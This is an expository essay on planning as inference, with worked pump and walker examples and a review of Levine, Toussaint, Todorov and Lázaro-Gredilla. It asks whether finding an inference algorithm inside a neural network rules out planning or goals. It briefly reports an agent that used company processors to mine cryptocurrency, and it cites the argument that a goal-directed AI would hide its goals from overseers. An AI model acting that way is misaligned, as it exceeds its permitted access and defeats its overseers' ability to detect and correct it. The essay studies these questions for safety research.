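# Planning as Inference, and Why a Recognized Inference Algorithm in a Neural Network Need Not Exclude Planning

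## Inference, planning and the claim in dispute

Planning as inference uses probability theory to choose actions. The method starts with a model of how actions lead to outcomes, treats the desired outcome as if it had already happened, and computes which actions probably led to it. This is relevant to the study of trained neural networks because researchers who examine their internals sometimes find a textbook inference algorithm. Whether such a finding shows that the network only predicts and has no goals depends on what inference, planning, goals and agency each involve, and people often conflate the last three.

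### Inference in a probability model

A probability model assigns a probability to every joint configuration of a set of variables. For example, a pump is either sound or faulty on any given day, but its operator cannot see which and has only a sensor that reads quiet or noisy. Suppose the pump starts out sound with probability 0.9, a sound pump breaks overnight with probability 0.1, a faulty pump stays faulty, and the sensor reads noisy on 80% of faulty days and 20% of sound days. These numbers determine the probability of every possible history of states and readings. A model of this form, with an unseen state that changes step by step and a reading at each step, is a hidden Markov model.

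Conditioning means taking some variables as observed, throwing out every configuration that disagrees with the observation, and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one:

$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(h, e)}{p(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $h$ is whatever remains unknown, and $p(h \mid e)$ is the posterior. If the sensor reads noisy on the first day, "sound" gets weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "faulty" gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The posterior probability of a fault is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

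That calculation is easy to do by hand for one day. Over 100 days, though, the pump has $2^{100}$ possible histories, more than $10^{30}$, which is too many to sum over one at a time. The calculation is still manageable because the model is a product of small pieces, called factors. Today's state depends only on yesterday's, and today's reading depends only on today's state. A factor graph is a diagram of such a product. It has a node for each variable, a node for each factor, and a line from every factor to the variables it depends on. For the pump, the graph is a chain of daily states with a reading attached to each.

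Sum-product message passing, also known as belief propagation, computes posteriors by passing messages along the lines of this graph. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982. A message is a list of numbers, one for each possible value of the variable at the line's end, and it summarizes everything on the far side of that line. To compute the message from a factor to a variable, the algorithm multiplies the factor by the messages from its other neighbors and sums over all the variables except the recipient. A variable's posterior is the product of all its incoming messages, rescaled to sum to one. If the graph has no loops, one pass in each direction gives the exact posteriors. Otherwise, the same updates give an approximation that can be wrong, and they sometimes never settle.

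On a chain the two passes have their own names. The forward messages run from past to present:

$$\alpha_t(s) = p(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s \mid s')\, \alpha_{t-1}(s')$$

where $s$ is the state on day $t$, $s'$ the state the day before, and $o_t$ the reading. Rescaled, $\alpha_t$ is the probability of today's state given all readings so far. Computing it is filtering, and the procedure is the forward algorithm. The backward messages run the other way:

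$$\beta_t(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid s')\, \beta_{t+1}(s')$$

with $s'$ now the state on the following day and $\beta$ equal to 1 on the last day. This is the probability of all the later readings if today's state is $s$. Multiplying $\alpha_t$ by $\beta_t$ and rescaling gives the posterior for day $t$ in the light of everything, later readings included, and that is smoothing.

If the sensor reads noisy on the second day too, the backward message to the first day is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for "sound" and 0.8 for "faulty". Multiplying the forward weights by these values gives 0.0468 and 0.064, so the probability that the pump was already faulty on day one rises from 31% to 58%. Planning as inference relies on this backward step, in which a later event changes the estimate of its earlier cause. If we replace the second reading with "the job got done" and the first day's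 state with an action, we can use the same arithmetic to decide what to do.

### Decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, which let the operator influence what happens. It consists of states, actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R$ received at each step. In its basic form, the decision-maker sees the current state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and planning in an MDP means finding a policy with high expected total reward.

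Value functions do the bookkeeping. In the notation of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward one expects from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the total one expects from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. For the best policy over a fixed number of steps, the values obey a recursion:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

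Suppose the operator can see whether the pump is sound or faulty and chooses each morning whether to run it or service it. Running a sound pump for a day earns 10, and running a faulty one earns 2. Servicing the pump earns nothing that day, but it will be sound the next morning. If the pump is faulty and one day is left, the operator should run it, because running it earns 2 and servicing it earns 0. If two days are left, the operator should service it and then run it, which earns 10, because running it both days earns only 4. The right action in the same state can therefore change with the time remaining, and the operator finds it by working backward from the last day.

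The value recursion looks much like the backward message. Both carry information from later steps to earlier ones through the transition probabilities. The value recursion has a reward where the message has the likelihood of a reading, and it takes a maximum over actions. Much of the argument about planning as inference concerns how much this similarity matters. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, draw the MDP as a factor graph, with factors for the dynamics and the rewards. They leave the policy out of the graph because it is what the inference is meant to return.

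### Planning, having a goal and being an agent

Planning here means choosing actions by their predicted consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best, and allows for two forms. A chess program that searches a tree of moves plans explicitly, while a chess network that proposes a move at once, after reinforcement learning (training by reward), has learned behavior that amounts to implicit planning. If that is right, a researcher who finds no search inside a network has not yet shown that it doesn't plan.

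Having a goal is different from planning. A route finder plans well, but its user supplies the destination, and it has no preference among towns. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting anything, so if it has a goal at all, it has one without planning. Being an agent also requires the means to act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

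The account of agency most relevant to the dispute comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI meant to be safe by design. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others. They test for it by checking whether the system breaks a symmetry, favoring one outcome over another when all else is equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from what one knows. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three to a high degree.

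In the earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same pillars. They say that a dangerous agent needs all of them and that removing any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues say only that removing one substantially reduces the risk. The 2025 paper also ties goal-directedness to memory, because a system that has arbitrarily chosen what to value needs some persistent state to store that choice.

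Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to pin down. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They don't count a classifier trained in the standard way, to give high probability to the correct labels, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. If the training weight on one class is doubled, they say, the classifier has a preference. That seems right as a description of what the designer did, but in the ideal case, doubling the weight produces the same classifier as standard training on data where that class appears twice as often. Either way, an input that should get a 40% probability for the favored class gets about 57%. So the same network could have a preference or a plain belief about base rates, and nobody could tell which from its weights without knowing how common the class really is.

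The three-part account also places inference under intelligence. Someone who finds a working inference algorithm in a network learns something about how capable the network is, but very little about its affordances. The dispute is over whether they also learn anything about its goals.

### What reverse-engineering delivers

Reverse-engineering a trained network means matching its internal computations to the steps of an algorithm that people already understand. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example, in which the algorithm is belief propagation. The researchers generated sequences of 16 symbols from a tree in which a root symbol produces two children according to a fixed table of probabilities, each child produces two more, and so on for four generations. Because they knew the tree and the table, they could use belief propagation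 to compute the exact probabilities for any missing symbol. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in a masked symbol. The transformer had four layers, one for each generation of the tree.

The network's probabilities closely matched the exact ones, even though training supplied only the correct symbols, not their probabilities. The match was looser but still strong on random sequences unlike the training data. The attention maps, which record how much each position draws on the others, showed the network combining neighboring positions in early layers and larger blocks in later ones, the same order in which belief propagation moves up the tree. Small readout networks trained on the frozen activations could recover a symbol's ancestors up to about the level of the layer they read from, but did worse on higher ancestors.

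The most telling test, to my mind-free reckoning of evidence, involved mistakes.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks on data with the longer-range correlations removed, then tested them on data that kept those correlations. Belief propagation based on the wrong model of the data makes predictable errors in this situation, and the networks matched its reduced accuracy at naming the root symbol. The researchers also worked out by hand how a transformer of this size could run belief propagation, but they say this construction does not exactly explain what the trained network computes.

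Results on hidden Markov models call for more caution in naming the algorithm a transformer uses. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters tracked the forward algorithm's uncertainty step by step and stayed close to it on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, which is hard to explain by memorization. But in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a small transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model almost exactly matched a different algorithm, a predictor that uses only a finite window of observations. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), the activations of an untrained transformer, included as a control, showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one's on the easy problems.

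### From "it runs inference" to "it has no goals"

Suppose, though, that we have identified the network's algorithm perfectly. The claim in dispute is then that, because the network runs a known inference algorithm, it has no goals.

The argument depends on the usually unstated premise that computing posteriors cannot be a way of choosing actions for their consequences. Planning as inference directly challenges that premise. An inference algorithm takes a model and some evidence and returns a posterior, and naming the algorithm specifies neither input. Garnier-Brun and colleagues had to compare their networks with several versions of belief propagation, one for each assumption about the tree, and the versions gave different answers for the same sequence. The model in their experiments described strings of symbols, but the same message-passing rules could be applied to a model of actions and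 rewards, and the "evidence" could be a success that nobody has observed.

A weaker claim, and one easier to defend, is that finding belief propagation in a network instead of tree search could reasonably lower our estimate of how likely the network is to plan. The size of that change should depend on how often networks that plan would contain message passing, and planning as inference gives us reason to think that some would.

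The strong version has an understandable appeal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes "implicit agency", its term for goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. It attributes the problem to training on text written by people who pursue goals, followed by reinforcement learning. One of its cases comes from researchers at Alibaba, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. Other researchers describe such behavior as misalignment and don't propose a single root cause. Still, if a system can acquire goals that no one designed, its developer's good intentions are poor evidence that it has none. Good behavior is not much better evidence, since a system with its own goals and less power than its overseers would have reason to hide those goals, as Bengio and colleagues argue. Finding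 a textbook algorithm inside the network would seem to avoid both problems.

A better argument for the appeal is that exact inference has only one right answer for a given model and consistent evidence. Bengio and colleagues emphasize that a predictor with a unique correct probability for every query has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. This argument works against a hidden agenda that would make answers depart from the correct posterior, but not against a goal already contained in the model or the query, because the correct posterior is then itself the plan. LawZero's case for a goal-free predictor, the Scientist AI, accordingly depends much more on how the system is trained and queried than on the name of an algorithm.

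Four views of how planning relates to inference bear on the claim. Many researchers treat planning as ordinary inference by adding an artificial variable for success and conditioning on it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues hold that planning is a distinct kind of inference that doesn't exactly match any of the standard kinds when actions have uncertain results. Proponents of active inference, a theory of perception and action, write goals into the model as prior beliefs about what the system will observe. LawZero's researchers maintain that inference can be kept free of goals. LawZero announced a formal safety case for this position in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026). The disagreements are about what someone asks the network, whether its model already contains a preference, what people or programs do with its answers, and how much of this anyone could detect by studying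 the trained network.

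## The view that planning is ordinary inference with success as evidence

Many machine learning researchers hold that choosing actions requires no mathematics beyond that needed to estimate a hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a standard reference for this view, contains one of the strongest statements of it, that decision making is "simply an inference problem in a particular type of graphical model". A graphical model is a probability model drawn as a diagram of variables and their dependencies, and a factor graph is one kind.

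Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computed their posterior, conditioned on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe the same conditioning from the decision-maker's point of view, as an assumption that its actions will bring reward. In Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* (2009), a goal is a "mental observation" of a future event. His example is a person who walks past an advertisement for ice cream and imagines eating one. The model treats the imagined event as if it had been observed, and inference fills in the steps that lead to it.

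The trick of turning reward into something observable dates from the 1980s. *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* credits the yes/no reward variable to Cooper in 1988. Toussaint finds the earliest work in the study of influence diagrams, graphical models with added nodes for decisions and utilities. Researchers there replaced the utility with a "success event" whose probability was proportional to it. Their methods worked back from the last decision, so they could not handle a process that goes on indefinitely. *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) came after Attias's work and brought planning, policy learning and the imitation of others into one framework. Meanwhile, control theorists were reaching similar results under names such as KL control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Levine regards all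 of these as one framework with one objective, reached by different derivations.

### A walker on three squares

For example, suppose a walker starts on the first of three squares in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and takes three steps. At each step it picks left or right at random. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the walker stays where it is. Picking left on square 1 also leaves it in place, and once it reaches square 3 it never leaves. We observe that the walker is on square 3 after the third step, and we want to infer which direction it picked first.

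Each backward message is the probability that the walker will end on square 3 if it makes its remaining choices at random, given its current square and the number of steps left.

| Steps left | On square 1 | On square 2 | On square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.56 | 1 |

On square 2 with one step left, the walker has to choose to move right and succeed, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With two steps left, it can reach square 3 immediately (0.4), or stay put (0.2) and still have a 0.4 chance on the next step. If it moves back to square 1, it can't reach square 3 in the one step left. The total is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. From square 1 with two steps left, the walker has to move right twice, so the message is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

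The first step can now be split by action. If the walker picks right, it lands on square 2 with probability 0.8 and stays on square 1 with probability 0.2, so its chance of ending on 3 is 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.416. If it picks left, it is still on square 1 with two steps left, and its chance is 0.16. The two choices were equally likely to begin with, so

$$p(\text{right first} \mid \text{at 3}) = \frac{0.416}{0.416 + 0.16} = \frac{0.416}{0.576} \approx 0.72$$

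If somebody saw the walker on square 3, this number describes the past, and the walker probably set off to the right. Now suppose the walker has not moved yet, and somebody wants it on square 3 after three steps. They enter "at 3" in the same place, do exactly the same calculation and get 0.72 again. The number is now part of a stochastic plan to go right with probability 0.72 and left with probability 0.28.

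The same messages also give the probabilities for later choices. On square 2 with two steps left, the posterior probability of moving right is 0.88/0.96, or about 0.92. On square 1 with two steps left, the probability is 1, because the walker can reach the goal in time only by moving right. These probabilities depend on where the walker is, so together they form a policy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, distinguish a policy from a plan in the strict sense, which is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Attias's method returns such a plan, the most probable action sequence given success, which for the walker is moving right three times.

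A 0.72 probability of going right first is slightly odd as advice, since going left first never helps. Left keeps its 28% because a walker who starts that way still has some chance of arriving, and an action's posterior probability depends on how likely it makes success. The advice is still useful, since a walker who follows the posterior policy at every step reaches square 3 about 79% of the time, compared with 29% for one who picks at random.

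### From a goal state to rewards

Most decision problems have rewards along the way and no single goal state. Levine handles them by adding a yes/no variable $O_t$ at each step, the optimality variable, with

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward. He writes this as an equality, which requires every reward to be zero or less, since a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them meets that requirement and leaves the posterior unchanged.

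The next step is to condition on $O_t = 1$ at every step. For a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big] \exp\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

with equal prior probabilities for all actions left out as a constant. The exponential can look arbitrary when it first appears, but this line explains it. The probabilities of success at separate steps multiply, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so total reward comes out by itself. If actions have certain results, every possible trajectory from the starting state has the same value in the square brackets. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the most reward, and a trajectory worth one unit less is about 2.7 times less probable.

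The backward messages are now the probability of success at every step from $t$ onward:

$$\beta_t(s, a) = \exp\big(r(s,a)\big) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s')$$

$$\beta_t(s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, \beta_t(s, a)$$

This is the recursion that revised the estimate of the pump's condition after a second noisy reading, with an exponentiated reward in place of the reading's likelihood. Bayes' rule gives the policy as $p(a \mid s, O_{t:T}=1) = p(a \mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)/\beta_t(s)$.

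Taking logarithms brings out the connection with ordinary planning. Write $Q_t(s,a) = \log \beta_t(s,a)$ and $V_t(s) = \log \beta_t(s)$. When each action has a certain result $s'$, and the constant from the uniform prior is dropped, the two recursions become

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

The first line is the usual value recursion, known as the Bellman equation. The second would normally take the maximum of $Q$ over actions. Here it takes the log of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest and somewhat above it when several are close. Hence the name "soft Bellman equation". When results are uncertain, the first line becomes

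$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \exp V_{t+1}(s')$$

which gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, a fault at the center of the case for treating planning as a distinct kind of inference.

The earlier pump example shows how soft the maximum is. On the last day, running a faulty pump earns a reward of 2 and servicing it earns 0, so under the ordinary recursion the operator always runs it. Under the soft version, the operator runs it with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, and otherwise services it for no benefit. With two days left, servicing has a $Q$ of about 10.0 and running has 4.1, so under the soft version the operator services the pump 99.7% of the time.

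Those percentages depend on the units. If the operator counted the same money in tens, the rewards on the last day would be 0.2 and 0, and the soft version would run the faulty pump only 55% of the time. Levine sets the scale explicitly by dividing the reward inside the exponential by a number called the temperature. As the temperature falls toward zero, the solution approaches the ordinary best policy. At any other temperature, inference solves a slightly different problem. He shows that when each action has only one possible result, the posterior policy maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the action choices, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. In this case, inference is therefore exactly equivalent to a version of planning that places some value on randomness.

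Two of Levine's remarks about notation matter to anyone who examines networks. The first is that the optimality variables are optional, because attaching a factor equal to $\exp(r(s,a))$ directly to the state and action gives the same inference procedure. A network could therefore run this procedure without any internal variable that stands for success. The second is that an unequal prior over actions can be absorbed into the reward. If the walker had a habit of going right, the posterior over its actions would be the same as if it had no habit and received a suitable reward for going right.

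### Expected reward without a fixed end

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, turn reward into evidence differently. They criticized Attias's method because it requires the number of steps to be fixed in advance, and because the most probable action sequence may not have the highest expected reward.

In their model the probability of "reward" is proportional to the reward itself, with no exponential. They also treat the length of the process as unknown. The process stops at a random time $T$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, and can pay out only at that moment. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Under these assumptions

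$$p(\text{reward} \mid s_0; \pi) = (1 - \gamma)\, V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward under policy $\pi$. The policy that makes the observation "reward" most probable is therefore the policy with the highest expected reward. This holds when actions are unreliable and when time has no limit, and the objective contains no bonus for randomness. It is probably the best single result in favor of the view.

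One pass of inference no longer gives the answer, though, because the best action now depends on the actions that follow, and those depend on the policy we are trying to find. Toussaint and Storkey use expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first computes posteriors under the current policy, and the second uses them to improve the policy. In the algorithm's textbook form, the second step adopts the posterior over actions as the new policy. For the walker, the probability of moving right is 0.72 after the first round and 0.77 after the second, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

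For their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey chose a greedier update, which picks the action most likely to lead to reward. With exact inference, the method amounts to policy iteration, a classical planning algorithm that evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats. The backward messages are proportional to the value function. They tested the method on a maze of 100 by 100 squares, where each action went astray with probability 0.2 and walls were traps. The policies matched those from two standard planning algorithms in every state that the agent had a real chance of visiting. Inference also needed fewer evaluations of the maze's transition probabilities. Toussaint and Storkey give this little weight, because the saving came from knowing the starting square, which the standard algorithms could also use.

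In another test, stronger movements were less accurate. The method found a policy like a sensible golfer's, with a strong first movement toward the target followed by smaller, more precise ones. This looks like planning by any ordinary standard, and the method produced it by passing messages between Gaussian distributions.

Toussaint later remarked that, for simple MDPs, a critic could say he had built a "rather fancy, complicated new theory" and ended up with a well-known algorithm. He saw the benefit in harder problems, with many variables or hidden states, where approximate inference methods become available. But the simple case is more useful for understanding what an inference algorithm in a network implies, because there running the inference is the same as running a standard planner.

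All of these constructions assume that the model of the world is known. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) objects that reinforcement learning is about controlling a system whose workings the learner doesn't yet know, and argues that Levine's framing has a simple flaw in that setting. The objection concerns how well the method works for a learner, so the messages still match the values when the model is known.

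### The duality of control and estimation

Engineers had found a similar match much earlier. The Kalman filter, introduced in 1960, estimates the state of a moving system from noisy readings and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. The linear-quadratic regulator steers a system toward a target by minimizing a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared control effort. In the paper that introduced the filter, Kalman showed that these estimation and control problems have the same mathematical structure.

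Todorov (2014), in lecture slides, sets their recursions side by side. With a single variable that moves by simple addition, they shrink to a line each:

$$\sigma_{t+1} = q + \frac{r\,\sigma_t}{r + \sigma_t} \qquad\qquad v_t = q + \frac{r\,v_{t+1}}{r + v_{t+1}}$$

On the left, $\sigma$ is the variance of the filter's error before each reading, $q$ is the variance of the system's random movement, and $r$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. On the right, $v x^2$ is the expected future cost of being off target by $x$, apart from a constant due to noise, and $q$ and $r$ are the weights on error and effort. If $q$, $r$ and the starting value are all 1, both recursions produce 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on. A researcher who found that sequence in a network's activations could not tell from the numbers alone whether they represented uncertainty about the present state or expected future cost.

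Kalman's pairing works only for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov calls it an artifact of that setting and gives two reasons why it was so hard to generalize for half a century. When a system has many variables, the pairing matches the matrix that describes how the system moves with its transpose, and a nonlinear system has nothing that corresponds to a transpose. It also matches cost with variance, although the usual link between costs and probabilities would match cost with the inverse of the variance. Todorov therefore replaces the Kalman filter with the information filter, a version that tracks the inverse of the variance.

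His general result rests on an exponential transform. Let $v(x,t)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $x$ at time $t$ onward, and define

$$z(x,t) = \exp\big(-v(x,t)\big)$$

A low future cost gives a high $z$. The transform does its work on a particular class of control problems, in which the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays $q(x)$ for being in state $x$, plus a charge for interfering with what the system would do if left alone, which Todorov calls the passive dynamics. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under these rules the minimization has an exact solution, and the Bellman equation turns into

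$$z(x,t) = \exp\big(-q(x)\big) \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x', t+1)$$

where $p(x' \mid x)$ is the passive dynamics. This is the backward recursion of a hidden Markov model in which the reading received has probability $\exp(-q(x))$ in state $x$. The best control is to make each next state as likely as $p(x' \mid x)\,z(x',t+1)$, rescaled to sum to one, and finding it requires no search over actions.

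The walker fits this scheme if its random wandering is the passive dynamics and ending anywhere except square 3 has infinite cost. The values of $z$ are then the entries in the table of backward messages. From square 1 with three steps left, the best controller moves the walker to square 2 with probability 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.288, or two thirds. This is also the probability that a walker later seen on square 3 was on square 2 after its first step. The posterior is exactly the optimal control here because the controller can influence where the walker lands and incurs a cost for doing so.

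Todorov also found that his estimation problems are very general, but the control problems that match them are a special family. He conjectures that control problems outside this family may have no matching estimation problem. This weakens the broadest form of the view, that all planning is ordinary inference, but the argument about networks only needs some planning to be ordinary inference.

### The same messages in a trained network

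Suppose a researcher examines a network trained on records of the walker and can read off 0.16, 0.48 and 1 from its activations for the three squares when two steps remain. These numbers are the backward messages. A colleague interested in perception could correctly call them the likelihood of a later sighting, and one interested in reinforcement learning could take their logarithms and correctly call the result a value function.

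The finding therefore does very little to distinguish planning from reconstruction. If the researcher initially gave the network a one in five chance of being a planner, and planners of this type carry the same messages as reconstructors, the chance is still one in five afterward. Finding repeated passes of inference wouldn't settle the matter either. Toussaint and Storkey's planner needs them because it uses expectation maximization, but expectation maximization is also a standard way to fit a hidden Markov model to data. In both uses, the posterior from one round sets the parameters for the next.

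Solway and Botvinick (2012) implemented planning by message passing in a neural network that approximates the messages. Their paper, *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference*, presents this as an account of how the brain makes choices. Botvinick and Toussaint compare the network's units with recordings from monkeys choosing between juice rewards. Some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, fire according to how much juice a particular eye movement will bring, regardless of what the alternative offers, and some of the network's units behaved the same way. Other units resembled neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to the value of one offer or of the option the animal chooses.

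The resemblance is weak evidence about brains. Botvinick and Toussaint say that most of the work so far is theoretical and that the field still needs predictions that distinguish this account from its rivals. But the network is a strong counterexample to the idea that a recognized inference algorithm excludes planning. Someone who examined it without knowing its history could correctly identify approximate message passing and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't plan. Solway and Botvinick built it for the purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often training produces such networks.

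### Inference without a goal

Planning and inference are equivalent as computations, but a computation can match a planner's without serving any goal, so not every inference is a plan. In Toussaint's framework, the inference machinery treats action variables like any others and only works out what fixing one variable implies for the rest. To get behavior out of it, he has to add the assumption that a posterior favoring some action leads to carrying that action out. Someone or something also has to enter the goal, such as getting ice cream, into the model as an observation. Both the assumption and the observation come from outside the message passing.

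The same methods can also infer an unknown goal. Verma and Rao use their framework for imitation as well as planning, and imitation in their sense includes inferring another agent's goal. A program that watches the walker and infers where it is heading could use a model of actions and outcomes much like a planner's, without having any goal for where the walker ends up.

Todorov's duality offers a more extreme case, since it supplies a matching control problem for any hidden Markov model, whether or not anyone faces that problem. In the pump example, when the sensor reads noisy, the matching controller receives a penalty equal to the negative log of that reading's probability. The penalty is $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22, for a faulty pump and $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61, for a sound one. Because the penalty is lower for a faulty pump, if the pump is sound today and tomorrow's reading will be noisy,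 the controller raises the chance of an overnight failure from 10% to 31%. An operator who hears the noise and works out the probability that the pump failed overnight also gets 31%, by the same arithmetic, despite wanting the pump to work.

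## The view that planning is a distinct kind of inference

A walker who follows the posterior policy reaches square 3 about 79% of the time, while one who always goes right reaches it 89.6% of the time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that planning needs its own kind of inference, and the kind they propose closes this gap. If they are right, an investigator might be able to tell from a network's computations whether it plans.

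The 89.6% comes from one change to the backward messages. The earlier messages averaged over the walker's two possible choices at each step. These take the better choice instead:

| Steps left | On square 1 | On square 2 | On square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.992 | 1 |

From square 1 with three steps left, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the walker on square 2, where its chance is 0.96. If the move fails, the walker stays on square 1, where its chance is 0.64. The total is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896. The calculation still sums over the possible outcomes of each move, but it takes the maximum over the moves available to the walker.

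### One energy term and several entropies

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several calculations. Marginal inference sums over every combination of states and actions. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the most likely combination. Marginal MAP inference sums over the states for each fixed sequence of actions and picks the sequence with the largest sum. Attias used MAP inference, and Levine uses it for standard planning but uses marginal inference for planning with a bonus for randomness. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, a 2017 chapter, identifies marginal MAP with conformant planning, in which the planner commits to its whole sequence of actions before it starts.

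Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare these calculations by writing each as variational inference, which turns a sum into an optimization. If every possible history $h$ of states and actions has a positive weight $f(h)$, then

$$\log \sum_h f(h) = \max_q \Big[ \langle \log f(h) \rangle_q + H(q) \Big]$$

where $q$ is any probability distribution over histories, the angle brackets mean an average under $q$, and $H$ is entropy. The first term favors histories with large weights, and the second favors spreading probability over many of them. The best $q$ gives each history a probability in proportion to its weight, which is the ordinary posterior.

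In an MDP, the weight of a history is the probability of its states given its actions, multiplied by $\exp(\lambda R)$, where $R$ is the total reward. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the scale of the rewards and is the inverse of Levine's temperature. Every type of inference then has the form

$$F_\lambda = \max_q \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[ -E_\lambda(q) + H^{\text{type}}(q) \Big]$$

with the same energy term,

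$$-E_\lambda(q) = \Big\langle \log P(s_1) + \sum_t \big[ \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \lambda R_t \big] \Big\rangle_q$$

Only the entropy term differs. The last column below gives the quantity that each type computes for the walker, before taking the logarithm.

| Type of inference | Entropy term | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t)$ | 2.304 |
| Planning | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | 0.896 |
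| Marginal MAP | $H(s_1) + \sum_t \big[ H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) - H(a_t) \big]$ | 0.896 |
| MAP | 0 | 0.64 |

The marginal figure exceeds 1 because it adds up the probabilities of success for all eight sequences of three actions. Dividing by eight, which is equivalent to giving the actions equal prior probabilities, yields the 0.288 from the earlier table. That prior subtracts $\log N_a$ from the entropy term at each step, where $N_a$ is the number of actions. The MAP figure is the probability of the most likely route, two successful moves in a row.

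The planning entropy follows from treating the policy as something to choose. Multiply the weight of each history by the policy's probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximize over $\pi$. In the variational form, the policy appears only in the average of $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the best choice is to make it equal to $q(a_t \mid s_t)$. This adds $-H(a_t \mid s_t)$ to the objective. The marginal entropy splits into two parts,

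$$H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) = H(a_t \mid s_t) + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

so the new term cancels the part that belongs to the actions. Marginal inference gives a bonus for uncertainty about both actions and outcomes, and planning inference gives it only for outcomes. That is why the walker's 28% chance of going left disappears.

Because the energy terms are identical, comparing the entropies puts the types in order:

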